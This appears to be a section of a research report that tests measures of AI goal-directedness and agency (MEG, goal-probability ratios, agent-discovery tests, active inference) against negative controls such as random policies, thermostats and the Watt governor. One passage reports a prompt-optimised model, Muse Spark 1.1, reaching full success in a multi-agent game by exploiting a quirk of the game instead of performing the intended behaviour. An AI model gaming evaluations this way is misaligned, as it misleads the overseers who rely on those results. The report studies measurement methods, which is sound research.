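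### Random behaviour in small samples

Calculating these scores requires knowing the policy itself, but often the researcher has only a record of what the system did. Averaging over the recorded moves gives a consistent estimate, meaning that it approaches the true score as the record grows. MacDermott and colleagues say the estimate is also unbiased, but it is biased if the researcher chooses β to fit the same moves, and with few moves the error can be as large as the whole scale.

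A mouse that picks a side at random has a true score of 0, but if the researcher sees only one move, the estimated score is 0.69 whichever way the mouse goes. This is because a very large positive β perfectly predicts a move towards the cheese, and a very large negative β perfectly predicts a move away from it. The 0.69 is calculated from the definition and does not appear in the paper.

With two moves, there is an even chance that both go the same way relative to the cheese, which again gives an estimate of 0.69. If the moves differ, nothing predicts them better than guessing and the estimate is 0, so the average is 0.35. With ten moves the average is 0.05, and for longer records it is roughly 1 divided by twice the number of moves.

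Even when the average is low, a single estimate can be well above zero. A random mouse has an 11 per cent chance of making at least eight of its ten moves in the same direction relative to the cheese. Its estimated score is then at least 0.19, which is the true score of a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A more flexible goal increases the error. If the utility can depend on both where the mouse ends up and where the cheese was, the random mouse's average estimate is 0.12 after ten moves, five with the cheese on each side.

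The averages for two and ten moves are the same as those for arbitrary fixed policies in two and ten situations, because in both cases someone has in effect tossed a coin two or ten times and then looked for a pattern. Watching the random mouse for longer brings its score down to zero, because its next moves break the pattern. An arbitrary fixed policy repeats its moves exactly when it is in the same situations, so the researcher has to put it in new ones to bring its score down.

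Two simple methods can correct the estimate for a random mouse. One is to choose β using half the moves and compute the score on the other half, where no prediction can beat guessing on average. The other is to simulate many random mice with equally short records and see how high their estimates go.

### Random policies as the baseline

The approach in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* makes arbitrary policies part of the definition. Imagine two machines that produce policies. One draws a policy at random from all the possible ones. The other draws a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is close to optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the number of times more likely it is to come from the optimising machine:

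G = P(policy | optimising machine) / P(policy | random machine)

The paper also describes a machine that assigns rewards to only some states or transitions before optimising. Its policies should need to look further ahead, so the paper treats them as even more goal-directed.

A score of 1 is neutral on this scale, so either machine is equally likely to produce the policy. The mouse example illustrates the ratio, though this calculation is not from the paper. The random machine produces each of the four fixed policies with probability 1/4. If the optimising machine assigns random rewards to getting and missing the cheese, it produces a cheese-seeker half the time and a cheese-avoider the other half. Those two policies score 2, while always-left and always-right score 0.

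The four scores average 1, as do the scores in any environment if the random machine can produce every policy. At most a tenth of arbitrary policies can therefore score 10 or more. MEG has no comparable limit on false positives.

The ratio and MEG also differ when the possible goals are very flexible. If rewards can depend on both where the mouse ends up and where the cheese was, the optimising machine produces all four policies equally often. The ratio therefore gives each policy the neutral score of 1, whereas MEG gives each its maximum score. The ratio handles this case better, because finding a goal that fits a policy is no evidence of goal-directedness when every policy fits some goal.

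The ratio is hard to compute because even an environment with ten states and four actions allows more than a million fixed policies. The researchers therefore estimated it with a classifier. They generated 10,000 environments of this size, found optimal policies for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest, then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of coming from the optimised group, the estimated score is p/(1 − p).

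Random policies make up half the training data, so a low score for a new random policy shows only that the classifier has learned its task. The features the classifier relies on are more informative. The most predictive one was whether the policy takes self-loops, which are actions that leave the system in its current state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed took fewer self-loops and tended to reach states with more onward options.

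This could easily produce false positives, because a policy that keeps moving without a destination would avoid self-loops like the optimised ones. Random policies that never take self-loops would make a good matched control, since a classifier that had learned only to detect movement would give them high scores.

The paper also tests the classifier on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The classifier had to distinguish models fine-tuned with feedback on every token (a piece of text) from those given feedback on only one or ten tokens per sequence. It succeeded to a useful degree, even on a dataset it had not seen. But both groups consist of trained models, so the result does not show where a model without goals would fall on the scale.

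### Random controls for language-model agents

In studies of language models that act as agents, random behaviour often serves to fix the bottom of the scale. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (model's average result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

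A random policy scores 0 by definition, and a model that does worse than random gets a negative score. In one task, the model measures blocks with an imprecise instrument and then has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, so two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. With three blocks in that range, the two tallest make a tower of 16.25 centimetres on average. A model that could identify the two tallest blocks every time, but whose towers averaged 15.5 centimetres, would score 0.4.

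An arbitrary fixed rule, such as always stacking the first two blocks on the list, would also score 0 on average, because the heights change from run to run. This measure therefore handles that control better than MEG does in the mouse's small world. However, the random baseline in this task always completes a tower, because Everitt and colleagues simulate it by picking two blocks and adding up their heights. A program that issued random commands would often fail to build one, and would score below zero if those failures were counted.

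A random agent can score well above zero. One example comes from *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which does not measure agency but scores language models on ten behavioural experiments completed in a web browser. Scores are out of 100 and depend partly on whether the results show the same effects as human data. An agent that pressed random keys averaged 31.31, mostly because of the scoring rules. On most tasks, an agent can earn 15 points for completing the experiment properly, and it gets half marks for an effect that matches the human direction but is not statistically significant. Random keys should produce the right direction about half the time, which is worth roughly 12 more points. The random agent, a negative control, also passed some of the tests for human-like effects so easily that Fernandez and colleagues tightened, replaced or dropped them.

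A random policy's score can also depend on which behaviour the researcher counts. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) studied a game in which an agent can pay to discover a danger facing another agent and then post a warning. A control that chose at random among the valid actions paid for the information half the time but passed on something usable only 2.5 per cent of the time, so it would have seemed fairly cooperative to anyone who counted only the payments.

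The same game shows how a fixed rule can succeed without the behaviour the researcher is looking for. After automatic optimisation of its prompt, the model Muse Spark 1.1 almost never paid for information, yet its team's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent. The new prompt exploited a pattern in the original game, where the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. The success rate fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

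Beating a random agent is a weak test, as Jia (2026) argues in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*. Jia tested whether an agent's choice changes when the decisive information changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details do. Besides highly random controls, Jia used a matched control that chose each action as often as the agent did but had no access to the decisive information. An agent can't beat this control just by favouring certain actions. The agents did better than the matched control in 236 of 240 combinations of model, set-up and task. Jia does not claim that the score measures agency.

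*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the moves of the language model GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes with the best possible moves. The main experiments include neither a randomly moving agent nor an untrained network. The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Part of this drop may reflect a change in the chance level. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so a random walker would be right about half the time, while in a maze with a single route it would be right about a quarter of the time. The model is well above chance in both settings, but testing a random walker in the same grids would have measured the difference.

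Arghal and colleagues did use a matched control in one test, which examined whether a useless key would distract the model. With the key on one of two equally short routes, the model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without it. They also trained a decoder, a separate program that predicts the model's upcoming moves from its internal activity. The best version got the next five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The decoder might have been solving the maze itself, so they varied its size and found that larger decoders did not consistently do better. The randomised-weights control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends would be a more direct check.

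## Do thermostats and other regulators score low?

A thermostat is a harder negative control for MEG than a random policy because it reliably brings about an outcome. MacDermott and colleagues do not score a thermostat, so the thermostat scores below are this report's calculations from their definition.

### A thermostat's MEG score

Suppose a room is cold or warm with equal probability, and a thermostat turns the heater on or off. The room becomes comfortable if the heater is on when the room is cold or off when it is warm, and uncomfortable otherwise. The decision is the heater's setting, the target is comfort, and the utility function gives +1 for a comfortable room and −1 for an uncomfortable one.

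The thermostat's problem has the same structure as the mouse's, with the room's temperature in place of the cheese's position and the heater's two settings in place of the mouse's two directions. A working thermostat always makes the room comfortable, so it scores 0.69 nats, the same as the mouse that always goes to the cheese. This is the maximum for a choice between two options.

| Device | MEG score for comfort |
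|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 0.69 |
| Thermostat that chooses wrongly one time in five, whether the room is cold or warm | 0.19 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | 0.69 |
| Heater stuck on | 0 |
| Heater switched by a coin toss | 0 |

The backwards thermostat heats the room when it is warm and lets it cool when it is cold. It gets the maximum score because MEG ignores the direction of the effect, as it did for the mouse that always ran from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score reflects how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident. That defence is weak here, because an electrician could produce exactly this device by accidentally crossing two wires.

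MEG's apparent success in giving the stuck heater a score of zero depends on the weather. If the room is cold 80 per cent of the time, a heater that is always on makes it comfortable 80 per cent of the time and scores 0.19. In a winter when the room is always cold, the stuck heater scores 0.69, the same as the thermostat. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG covers only the conditions in which the system operates, and suggest that changing those conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

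If a thermostat has no goals, its MEG score of 0.69 is a false positive. A follower of Dennett could accept the score, because assuming that the thermostat "will do whatever makes the room comfortable" predicts its behaviour better than guessing. But MEG also does poorly on a ranking test, where it scores the thermostat the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese and higher than one that finds it 80 per cent of the time.

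### Comparing raw scores

MEG scores add up over independent decisions, so a thermostat's total grows for as long as it runs. The best policy in CliffWorld, where an agent has to get past a cliff in the wind, scored 37.8, which a thermostat reaches after about 55 switching decisions. At one decision a minute, the thermostat would pass the CliffWorld agent within an hour and have about 1,000 nats after a day. That total would be about 26 times the CliffWorld agent's, but it would not show that the thermostat was 26 times as goal-directed.

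The total makes more sense as an amount of evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. A hundred heads in a row are stronger evidence than ten that a coin has two heads. Likewise, a day's record is stronger evidence than a minute's that the thermostat isn't switching at random, even though the thermostat itself hasn't changed.

An obvious remedy, dividing each score by the maximum for that number of decisions and options, puts the thermostat at the top of the scale because its task is so easy that it never makes a mistake. A chess master who occasionally blunders would score lower. Scores are easier to compare when the systems face the same task with the same options. For example, one could compare the thermostat with a person who works the heater by hand, though the thermostat would probably still score higher.

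### Would the thermostat adapt?

The stuck heater in a cold winter produces comfort only by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any object could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would act differently if it knew its actions had different effects, as Mr Jones would if his grass needed less water.

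They illustrate the idea with a mouse on ice. The mouse steps left or right, and the ice carries it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and stepping left 30 per cent. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four, the odds reverse, and a mouse that has learned about the ice should start stepping left.

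The formal test distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's step and its final position, from mechanisms, which are the rules that govern those variables. The slipperiness of the ice is a mechanism, and so is the mouse's rule for choosing a step. The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. The change has to last many rounds so that the mouse can learn about it.

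The mouse's rule could still change for some other reason. Perhaps slippery ice is colder, and cold makes the mouse turn left. The experimenter therefore repeats the test so that the mouse's steps have no effect on what happens next, for example by placing it at random whichever way it steps. If the mouse had been responding to the consequences of its steps, its rule should no longer depend on the ice, so a rule that still changes with the ice must have some other cause.

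An installed thermostat fails this test. If a cooler replaced the heater, the thermostat would still close its switch whenever the room was cold, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the switch would control a cooler, they would probably have made the thermostat close it when the room was warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent when taken together, because that combination adapts.

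They treat artificial systems the same way. A program trained by trial and error usually stops learning when training ends, so the finished program fails the test on its own but passes when considered together with its training. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

These two verdicts are consistent because they concern different systems. A researcher who uses a thermostat as a negative control therefore has to decide beforehand where the system ends. Adding a householder who would notice the cold and rewire the switch also makes the thermostat part of an agent. The result for the rock in the pipe can change in the same way. A rock that rolled there would have been no different if the pipe had been wider. But a plumber who picked the rock from a heap because it fitted would have picked a bigger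 one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass the test.

Including the process that created an object makes the test much easier to pass. Nearly every manufactured object comes from people who would have made it differently for a different job, so even a doorstop or a spoon would pass. It seems more natural to call the makers agents, but not the spoon. The case for including the creation process is stronger when that process contains no obvious agent, as in automated training, because there would otherwise be nothing to attribute the adaptation to.

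### What counts as changing the rule?

MEG can give the same score to two thermostats that differ in their ability to adapt. Suppose an engineer adds a circuit to one thermostat that reverses its switching rule if the room gets colder for ten minutes after the switch closes. With an ordinary heater, the modified thermostat behaves exactly like the original, so MEG gives both the same score. When the experimenter installs a cooler, only the modified one adapts. The pair is therefore a good matched control for the adaptation test.

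But one could also say that the modified thermostat has always followed one longer rule, which includes the instruction to reverse after ten minutes of cooling. On this description, the device has a fixed policy with some memory, and it fails the test. MacDermott and colleagues similarly object that one can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only in the version that has them.

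Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm identifies agents correctly under certain assumptions, including that only an agent's decision rule responds to changes in the effects of its own variable. Under that assumption, the modified thermostat must be an agent, because its rule responds in this way. The proof therefore can't be used to test whether some systems adapt without being agents, as a negative control would. The paper includes one example with no agents, a chain in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, and the algorithm correctly finds none. That example is worked out on paper, and it is an easy control because nothing in it adapts.

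*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into three classes. A Class I system reacts only to its present input. A Class II system also has a memory, but its rule for using the input and memory is fixed. A Class III system changes its own rule as a result of its past activity. Kagan and colleagues argue that being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

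They place the thermostat in Class I, even if it adjusts its own threshold. They argue this from their definitions, not from their simulation, where an outside signal works the thermostat's switch. This placement also fits awkwardly with their examples of Class II, which include "bang-bang" thermostats, which switch fully on or fully off. A thermostat that goes on below 19 degrees and off above 21 needs a little memory, because at 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. Class II therefore seems the better place for it, but it still falls short of Class III.

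Their simulated example of Class III is more surprising. It is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages, with added circuitry that adjusts its response. One adjustment raises the input when the average internal state is below a target and lowers it when the average is above. A thermostat works the same way, except that it regulates a room and this device regulates itself. The adjustment rule never changes. If this device qualifies because it has a rule that alters another rule, the modified thermostat should qualify too.

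Ferreira also argues from definitions and gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback and revision because it senses the effect of its own switching. However, Ferreira classifies it as a "delegated system", not an agent.

### The Watt governor as a predictor

The Watt governor, which Nagel used as an example, regulates a steam engine's speed as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls hanging from it on hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms closes the steam valve, so the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again. The engine soon settles at a steady speed.

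*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) recounts how van Gelder used the governor in 1995 as an example of a system that does its job without representing anything. A computer doing the same job would measure the engine's speed and then calculate what to do, whereas the governor's parts simply push and pull on one another.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, chose the governor for that reason. They wanted to see whether it would also fit active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error. It can revise the prediction or act on the world until the prediction comes true. For example, someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can either stop expecting to be warm or put on a coat.

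Close to its steady speed, the engine with its governor obeys a simple equation:

rate of change of engine speed = −sin(ψ₀) × (k / I) × (ψ − ψ₀)

Here ψ is the angle of the arms, and ψ₀ is the angle at which the engine runs steadily under its present load. The constant k links the arms to the engine's turning force, and I is the inertia of the flywheel. The engine slows down when the arms are above ψ₀ and speeds up when they are below it. Baltieri and colleagues derived the same equation from active inference by renaming each part.

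| In the steam engine | In active inference |
|---|---|
| Angle of the arms, ψ | What the governor "observes" |
| Steady angle for the present load, ψ₀ | What it "predicts" |
| Difference between them, ψ − ψ₀ | Prediction error |
| k / I | Precision, the weight given to the error |
| Change in the engine's speed | Action that reduces the error |

The derivation starts with a model that the governor supposedly has of the engine, in which the observed angle equals a hidden state plus noise, and the hidden state drifts towards ψ₀. Two further assumptions make the equations match. The first is that the drift is extremely fast, so the governor's estimate of the hidden state goes straight to ψ₀ and stays there. Observations then can't change the estimate, so the account no longer involves perception, only action to bring the angle to ψ₀.

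The second assumption sets the remaining constants. Baltieri and colleagues set the precision to k / I, a learning rate to 1, and the effect of action on the angle to sin(ψ₀). With these values, the equation for action becomes the equation for the engine. They say openly that they chose the values to produce this exact match, so it is weak evidence that the governor predicts anything.

In the paper's equations, the steady angle that the governor supposedly predicts depends on the engine's load, and so does the steady speed. If the load increases by 10 per cent, the arms settle lower and the engine runs nearly 5 per cent slower (by this report's calculation). Because the "predicted" angle falls as the load rises, the arms still settle at that angle even though the engine runs too slowly for its owner. The goal that active inference assigns to the governor therefore differs slightly from the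 one for which the engineer installed it.

The mathematics also doesn't show which part is the agent. Baltieri and colleagues remark that one could equally treat the engine as an agent that controls its observations of the governor. They mention that a theory of agency based on asymmetry between a system and its surroundings might settle the choice, but leave this for later work.

They conclude that looking for the model inside the governor would be a "category mistake", because the noise terms and the fast drift belong to the scientist's description and couldn't be found by taking the governor apart. They compare it to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then works out how hard to push. They still think active inference is a useful mathematical language for describing control. But virtually any system can be described this way, so the description explains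 little about what makes a system cognitive. A test that counts a system as an agent whenever it can be described as reducing prediction error gives a false positive for the governor.

### Being a model and having one

Defenders of active inference can accept all this and still say that brains are different. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) hold that, from an outside observer's point of view, the governor *is* a model of its surroundings, but it does not *have* a model that it uses to make inferences. They think systems with brains are better described as having models when we model them as predicting their own sensory input. *The empire strikes back* (2021) discusses a related distinction between "inference with a model", where the features belong to the scientist's model, and "inference within a model",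 where they are present in the system itself.

The idea that a regulator is a model comes from a 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby. They meant roughly that a regulator's states mirror those of the system it controls, as the height of the governor's arms mirrors the engine's speed. Having a model should require more than this. If researchers could measure the difference between mirroring a system and having a model of it, active inference could give the governor a low score and a brain a high one.

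One proposed definition of "having" a model includes every regulator. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start with an observer who decides which conditions count as good, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees. A device is a good regulator if it and its surroundings can start in some set of good conditions and never leave that set. For each state of the device, the observer lists the states of the surroundings that can occur with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues call this list the device's "belief". They prove that these beliefs change consistently with the evidence, though they may lose information.

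An invented example shows how this applies to a thermostat. The room can be at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and each minute it warms by one degree if the heater is on or cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19, switches it off at 21 and changes nothing at 20. When the heater is on, the room is at 19 or 20, so the thermostat's "belief" is "19 or 20". When the heater is off, its "belief" is "20 or 21". If the heater is on and the sensor then reads 21, the thermostat switches the heater off, and its new belief correctly includes 21.

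Even a doorstop qualifies under the theorem. It has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial. At the other extreme, they imagine a detective whose beliefs change with every clue. They suggest that what matters is how closely a system's states are intertwined with its surroundings. They mention that one could compare interpretations numerically but do not propose a formula.

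Mutual information is a natural candidate. In the three-temperature room, the temperature has 1.5 bits of entropy, and knowing whether the thermostat is on or off reduces this to 1 bit. The thermostat therefore shares 0.5 bits with the room, while the doorstop shares none with the door. This ordering is sensible, but a thermometer on the wall shares all 1.5 bits and regulates nothing. Mutual information measures how well a state reflects its surroundings, a property closer to being a model than to having one. Virgo and colleagues say that their notion of having a model might count as "being" one in the older terminology.

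Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a more demanding test, in which the experimenter tries to extract a model from the system's choices. The system must accept many different goals, including sequences of smaller goals. The experimenter repeatedly offers it a choice between two incompatible goals, either of which would count as success. A competent agent chooses the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices reveal how likely it is that a given action leads to a given result. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

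√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability, n is the number of smaller goals in the longest sequence the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For example, if a perfect agent can handle sequences of 51 goals, an estimate of an even chance will be off by at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.14.

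Baltieri and colleagues could choose the constants in the governor's supposed model, but here the agent's choices determine the answer, so two experimenters who followed the procedure would get the same one. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain such a model, even if the agent is perfect. No procedure can extract anything useful about the probabilities from that sort of agent.

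A thermostat and a governor would both score low on this test because they give the experimenter very little to learn from. Turning a thermostat's dial can change its goal from 20 degrees to 22, but the thermostat cannot choose between two goals or follow a sequence of them. If we assume that it is competent, we can infer from its switching that the heater warms the room, but not by how much or how quickly. The governor's target changes only with the load or when someone alters the machine. However, a low score does not prove that a system lacks a model. An animal that knew its territory in detail but had only one goal would also give the experimenter few choices to learn from.

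Seth and colleagues suggest a test that does not depend on having many goals: we are justified in saying that a system has a model if this leads to testable predictions that we would not otherwise have made. They do not carry out such a test on the governor, but one could break the gearing between the engine and the spindle. A controller with a model of the engine could estimate the speed from the valve's position and keep working for a while. The governor's arms would fall as the spindle stopped, which would open the valve completely and make the engine race.

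An experimenter could measure this by cutting off a controller's input and timing how long it keeps the engine near its proper speed. The governor should do badly, and a computer running a simulation of the engine should do much better. A valve fixed in its usual position would be a useful negative control, because it might also hold the speed for some time if the load stayed the same. Varying the load after the cut, on a schedule given to the controller beforehand, would distinguish the fixed valve from a controller that simulates the engine. The result would still be a matter of degree, as Seth and colleagues expect, since a controller might model light loads accurately and heavy loads poorly.

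## Does a rival mechanical explanation keep simple devices from counting as agents?

The thermostat's maximum MEG score was easy to get because MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal only with uniform guessing, not with a rule such as "heat when cold". In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) do compare goals with such rules. They describe a system both as a device that reacts to its inputs and as an agent that pursues a goal, then calculate which description fits its behaviour better.

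### From two explanations to one probability

Each description assigns a probability to the system's recorded path. There are many possible rules and many possible goals, so Orseau and colleagues average over all the rules in a "device" family and all the goals in an "agent" family. If M_d and M_g are the two averages, and the system was equally likely to be a device or an agent before anyone watched it, Bayes' rule gives

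P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

For example, if the path's average probability is 1 in 1,000 under the devices and 1 in 250 under the agents, the system has a 0.8 probability of being an agent.

The probability of a long path is tiny, so the paper reports its negative natural logarithm. The family with the lower value predicts the path better, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.72. Because these values come from averages, a family that can imitate almost anything is penalized for its flexibility. It spreads its probability over many paths and leaves little for the one that occurred.

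### Circles, walls and balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's only inputs are its last move and what lies directly ahead, which is a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. These inputs give 24 possible contexts and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The family also includes devices that follow a rule imperfectly.

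In each context, the device family starts by giving every move a probability of 1/4 and then adjusts to what the triangle does. If the triangle keeps circling a two-by-two block of empty squares, only four contexts occur, and the triangle makes the same move each time a context recurs. The predicted probability of that move is 1/4 on the first visit, 2/5 on the second, 3/6 on the third and so on. Summing the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over 24 steps gives 17.7. This calculation is not in the paper, but the published figure for a 25-step circling path is 18.01.

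The agent family has only four goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights. An agent takes one of the shortest routes to its balloon, except that it makes some other move at a fixed error rate. Before any moves are observed, all error rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The negative log probability of a path of T steps without a mistake is at most ln 4 for the unknown goal, plus ln(T + 1) for the unknown error rate, plus ln 2 for each square where two moves are equally good.

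The costs below are published, and the odds follow from them.

| Path | Device cost | Agent cost | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for "device" |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for "device" |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for "agent" |
| Roundabout route to a balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for "agent" |
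| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for "device" |

For the straight path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e to the power 6.85 is about 940.

Two other figures in the paper do not match the published costs. The negative logarithm of the probability that the system is an agent should be 19.47 for the circling path, but the paper prints 19.40, possibly a copying error. For the wall-following path it should be 25.46, but the paper prints 17.24. That gap is too large for rounding, so at least one of the wall-following figures is wrong. If 17.24 is correct, the odds are about 31 million to 1 instead of 110 billion to 1, but the verdict is still "device".

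Most people would expect these results, and the two repetitive paths are useful negative controls because they are orderly but don't lead anywhere. However, the experimenter can steer the triangle through any sequence of moves, so the labels describe how a path looks, not what produced it. For example, a person who walks in circles on purpose would be labeled a device.

The odds also don't measure how strongly a system pursues its goal. The roundabout route to the blue balloon is nearly twice as long as the shortest one, which takes 36 steps. Yet the odds that an agent produced it are about a hundred times the odds for the direct path to a different balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach. Reaching it, even by a clumsy route, is therefore strong evidence of a goal.

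### The random walk

The formula gives the random walk a 92 per cent probability of being a "device" and only 8 per cent of being an "agent", so it passes this negative control for agency. But a random policy doesn't react to anything, so it is odd to call it a device with such confidence.

Pure noise, with all four moves equally likely at every step, explains the moves better than either the device family or the agent family. It gives 100 moves a negative log probability of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, lower than the device family's 141.6 and the agent family's 144.1. The paper does not make this comparison. If noise were added as a third family with an equal prior, its posterior probability would be about 95 per cent, with about 5 per cent for "device" and less than half of one per cent for "agent". The paper's table lists only 99 moves, and the device formula applied to that table gives exactly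 141.64. The noise figure for 99 moves is 137.2, which would widen its lead over the device family.

So the 92 per cent reflects which family fits the path less badly, although neither explains it. The device family can represent pure noise exactly, but it has to learn the four equal probabilities separately in each context, and the walk passed through eight contexts. The agent family can only approximate noise. If one move out of four is best, an error rate of 75 per cent makes all four equally likely, but if two are best, the rate has to be 50 per cent. Orseau and colleagues found that the best single rate was about 60 per cent. They recognise that random behaviour is hard to explain either way and point to the poor fit in both columns, but a reader who sees only the final probability would miss this.

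A small change to the agent family would reverse the result. Suppose we add a fifth "goal" of complete indifference, under which every move is equally good. An indifferent agent moves at random, so the agent family's score falls to about 140.2 (lower is better), and the odds become 4 to 1 for "agent". It would be absurd to conclude that the triangle is probably an agent with no preferences.

Comparing each family with noise first would prevent both mistakes. For the 25-step circle, noise scores 34.7, where lower is better. The device family scores more than 16 units below that and the agent family scores worse than noise, so the "device" result is meaningful there. For the 66-step route to the balloon, noise scores 91.5 and both families do better, the agent family by more.

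### Changing what the families contain

On one path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. The device family scores 64.5 on this path, where lower is better. An agent that must keep the same goal throughout scores 92.1, so the odds favor "device" by about a trillion to 1. An agent that may change goals scores 30.3 on the same path, and the odds then favor "agent" by about 700 trillion to 1.

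Orseau and colleagues reasonably allow the agent's goal to change, since people often change their minds halfway. In their model, the chance of a switch at step t is 1 in t + 1, so switches become rarer as the path goes on. Even if the agent never switches, allowing for switches raises the log loss only slightly, by at most ln(t + 1), or about 4.6 after 100 steps. They allowed switches only for this path and report that doing so makes little difference to the others.

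The devices could not switch rules the way agents could switch goals. A robot vacuum cleaner might spiral for a minute and then follow the walls, and a device family with one fixed rule per path would predict it poorly. Letting devices switch rules on the same terms would make the comparison fairer. The goal-switching path might still be classified as an agent's, because 30.3 is a very low figure to beat.

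The list of goals matters just as much. The circling triangle looks like a device partly because none of the four goals rewards going in circles. The paper's general definition lets a goal depend on the whole history of moves, so one could add a fifth goal for which the next step of the circle is always the best move. With equal weights, the agent family's negative log probability for the 25-step circle would fall from 37.5 to about 4.9 nats, and the odds would go from 290 million to 1 for "device" to about 500,000 to 1 for "agent".

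This is the problem of invented goals again. McGregor, who is also the McGill of the 2018 paper, later worked on a more general version. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) let the theorist choose both a goal and the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. They prove that every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some such combination, and that no non-deterministic behaviour is. Choosing the beliefs as well as the goal makes it even easier to rationalise a device. For example, a thermostat wired backwards is acting sensibly to make the room comfortable if we suppose it "believes" that its switch controls a cooler.

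McGregor and colleagues say their theorem challenges the 2018 Bayesian approach, because optimal behaviour has no special feature by which an observer could recognise it. Their own framework shows which goals and beliefs an observer may attribute to a system, but not which attributions are better. They suspect the answer lies in limits on what a system can compute or remember.

Choosing a different rival also changes the comparison. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* compares policies with optimised ones and random ones. It has no separate family for reaction rules, so a wall-follower has to count as more like one or the other. The paper also notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds.

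### Weighting rules and goals by length

One could object that the circle-loving goal is contrived and should carry less weight than "reach the red balloon". Orseau and colleagues propose a general way to do this using the Solomonoff prior, which weights each explanation by the length of the shortest computer program for it, halving the weight with every extra bit. They did not use this prior in the gridworld, so what follows is a theoretical argument.

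If there is no limit on the programs, each family can imitate the other. A device can contain a planner, a program that takes a goal and works out the best move. Any agent can then be written as a device whose program is longer by the length of the planner. If the planner takes 20 bits, the odds for "agent" cannot exceed 2 to the power 20, about a million to 1, however long the researcher watches.

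A description in terms of goals can also imitate a mechanical rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a deterministic policy in two ways. The first pairs a reward that favours exactly the policy's moves with a planner that takes whichever move has the highest immediate reward. The second uses a planner that ignores rewards and just follows the policy, as a mechanical device would. They prove that both descriptions are among the shortest possible, as long as the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. A preference for short programs therefore can't be relied on to separate rules from goals, because a goal that copies a rule takes only slightly longer to describe than the rule.

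Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior for the devices, which also counts a program's running time. A device with a planner inside it is then penalized for all its planning, so it can no longer imitate an agent with only a small penalty. But they warn that this could make everything look like an agent. The agent family isn't penalized for planning, because the researcher works out the best moves for each goal and doesn't count that computation. If a goal can copy any rule, and only the rule is penalized for running time, the measure will tend to favor the goal.

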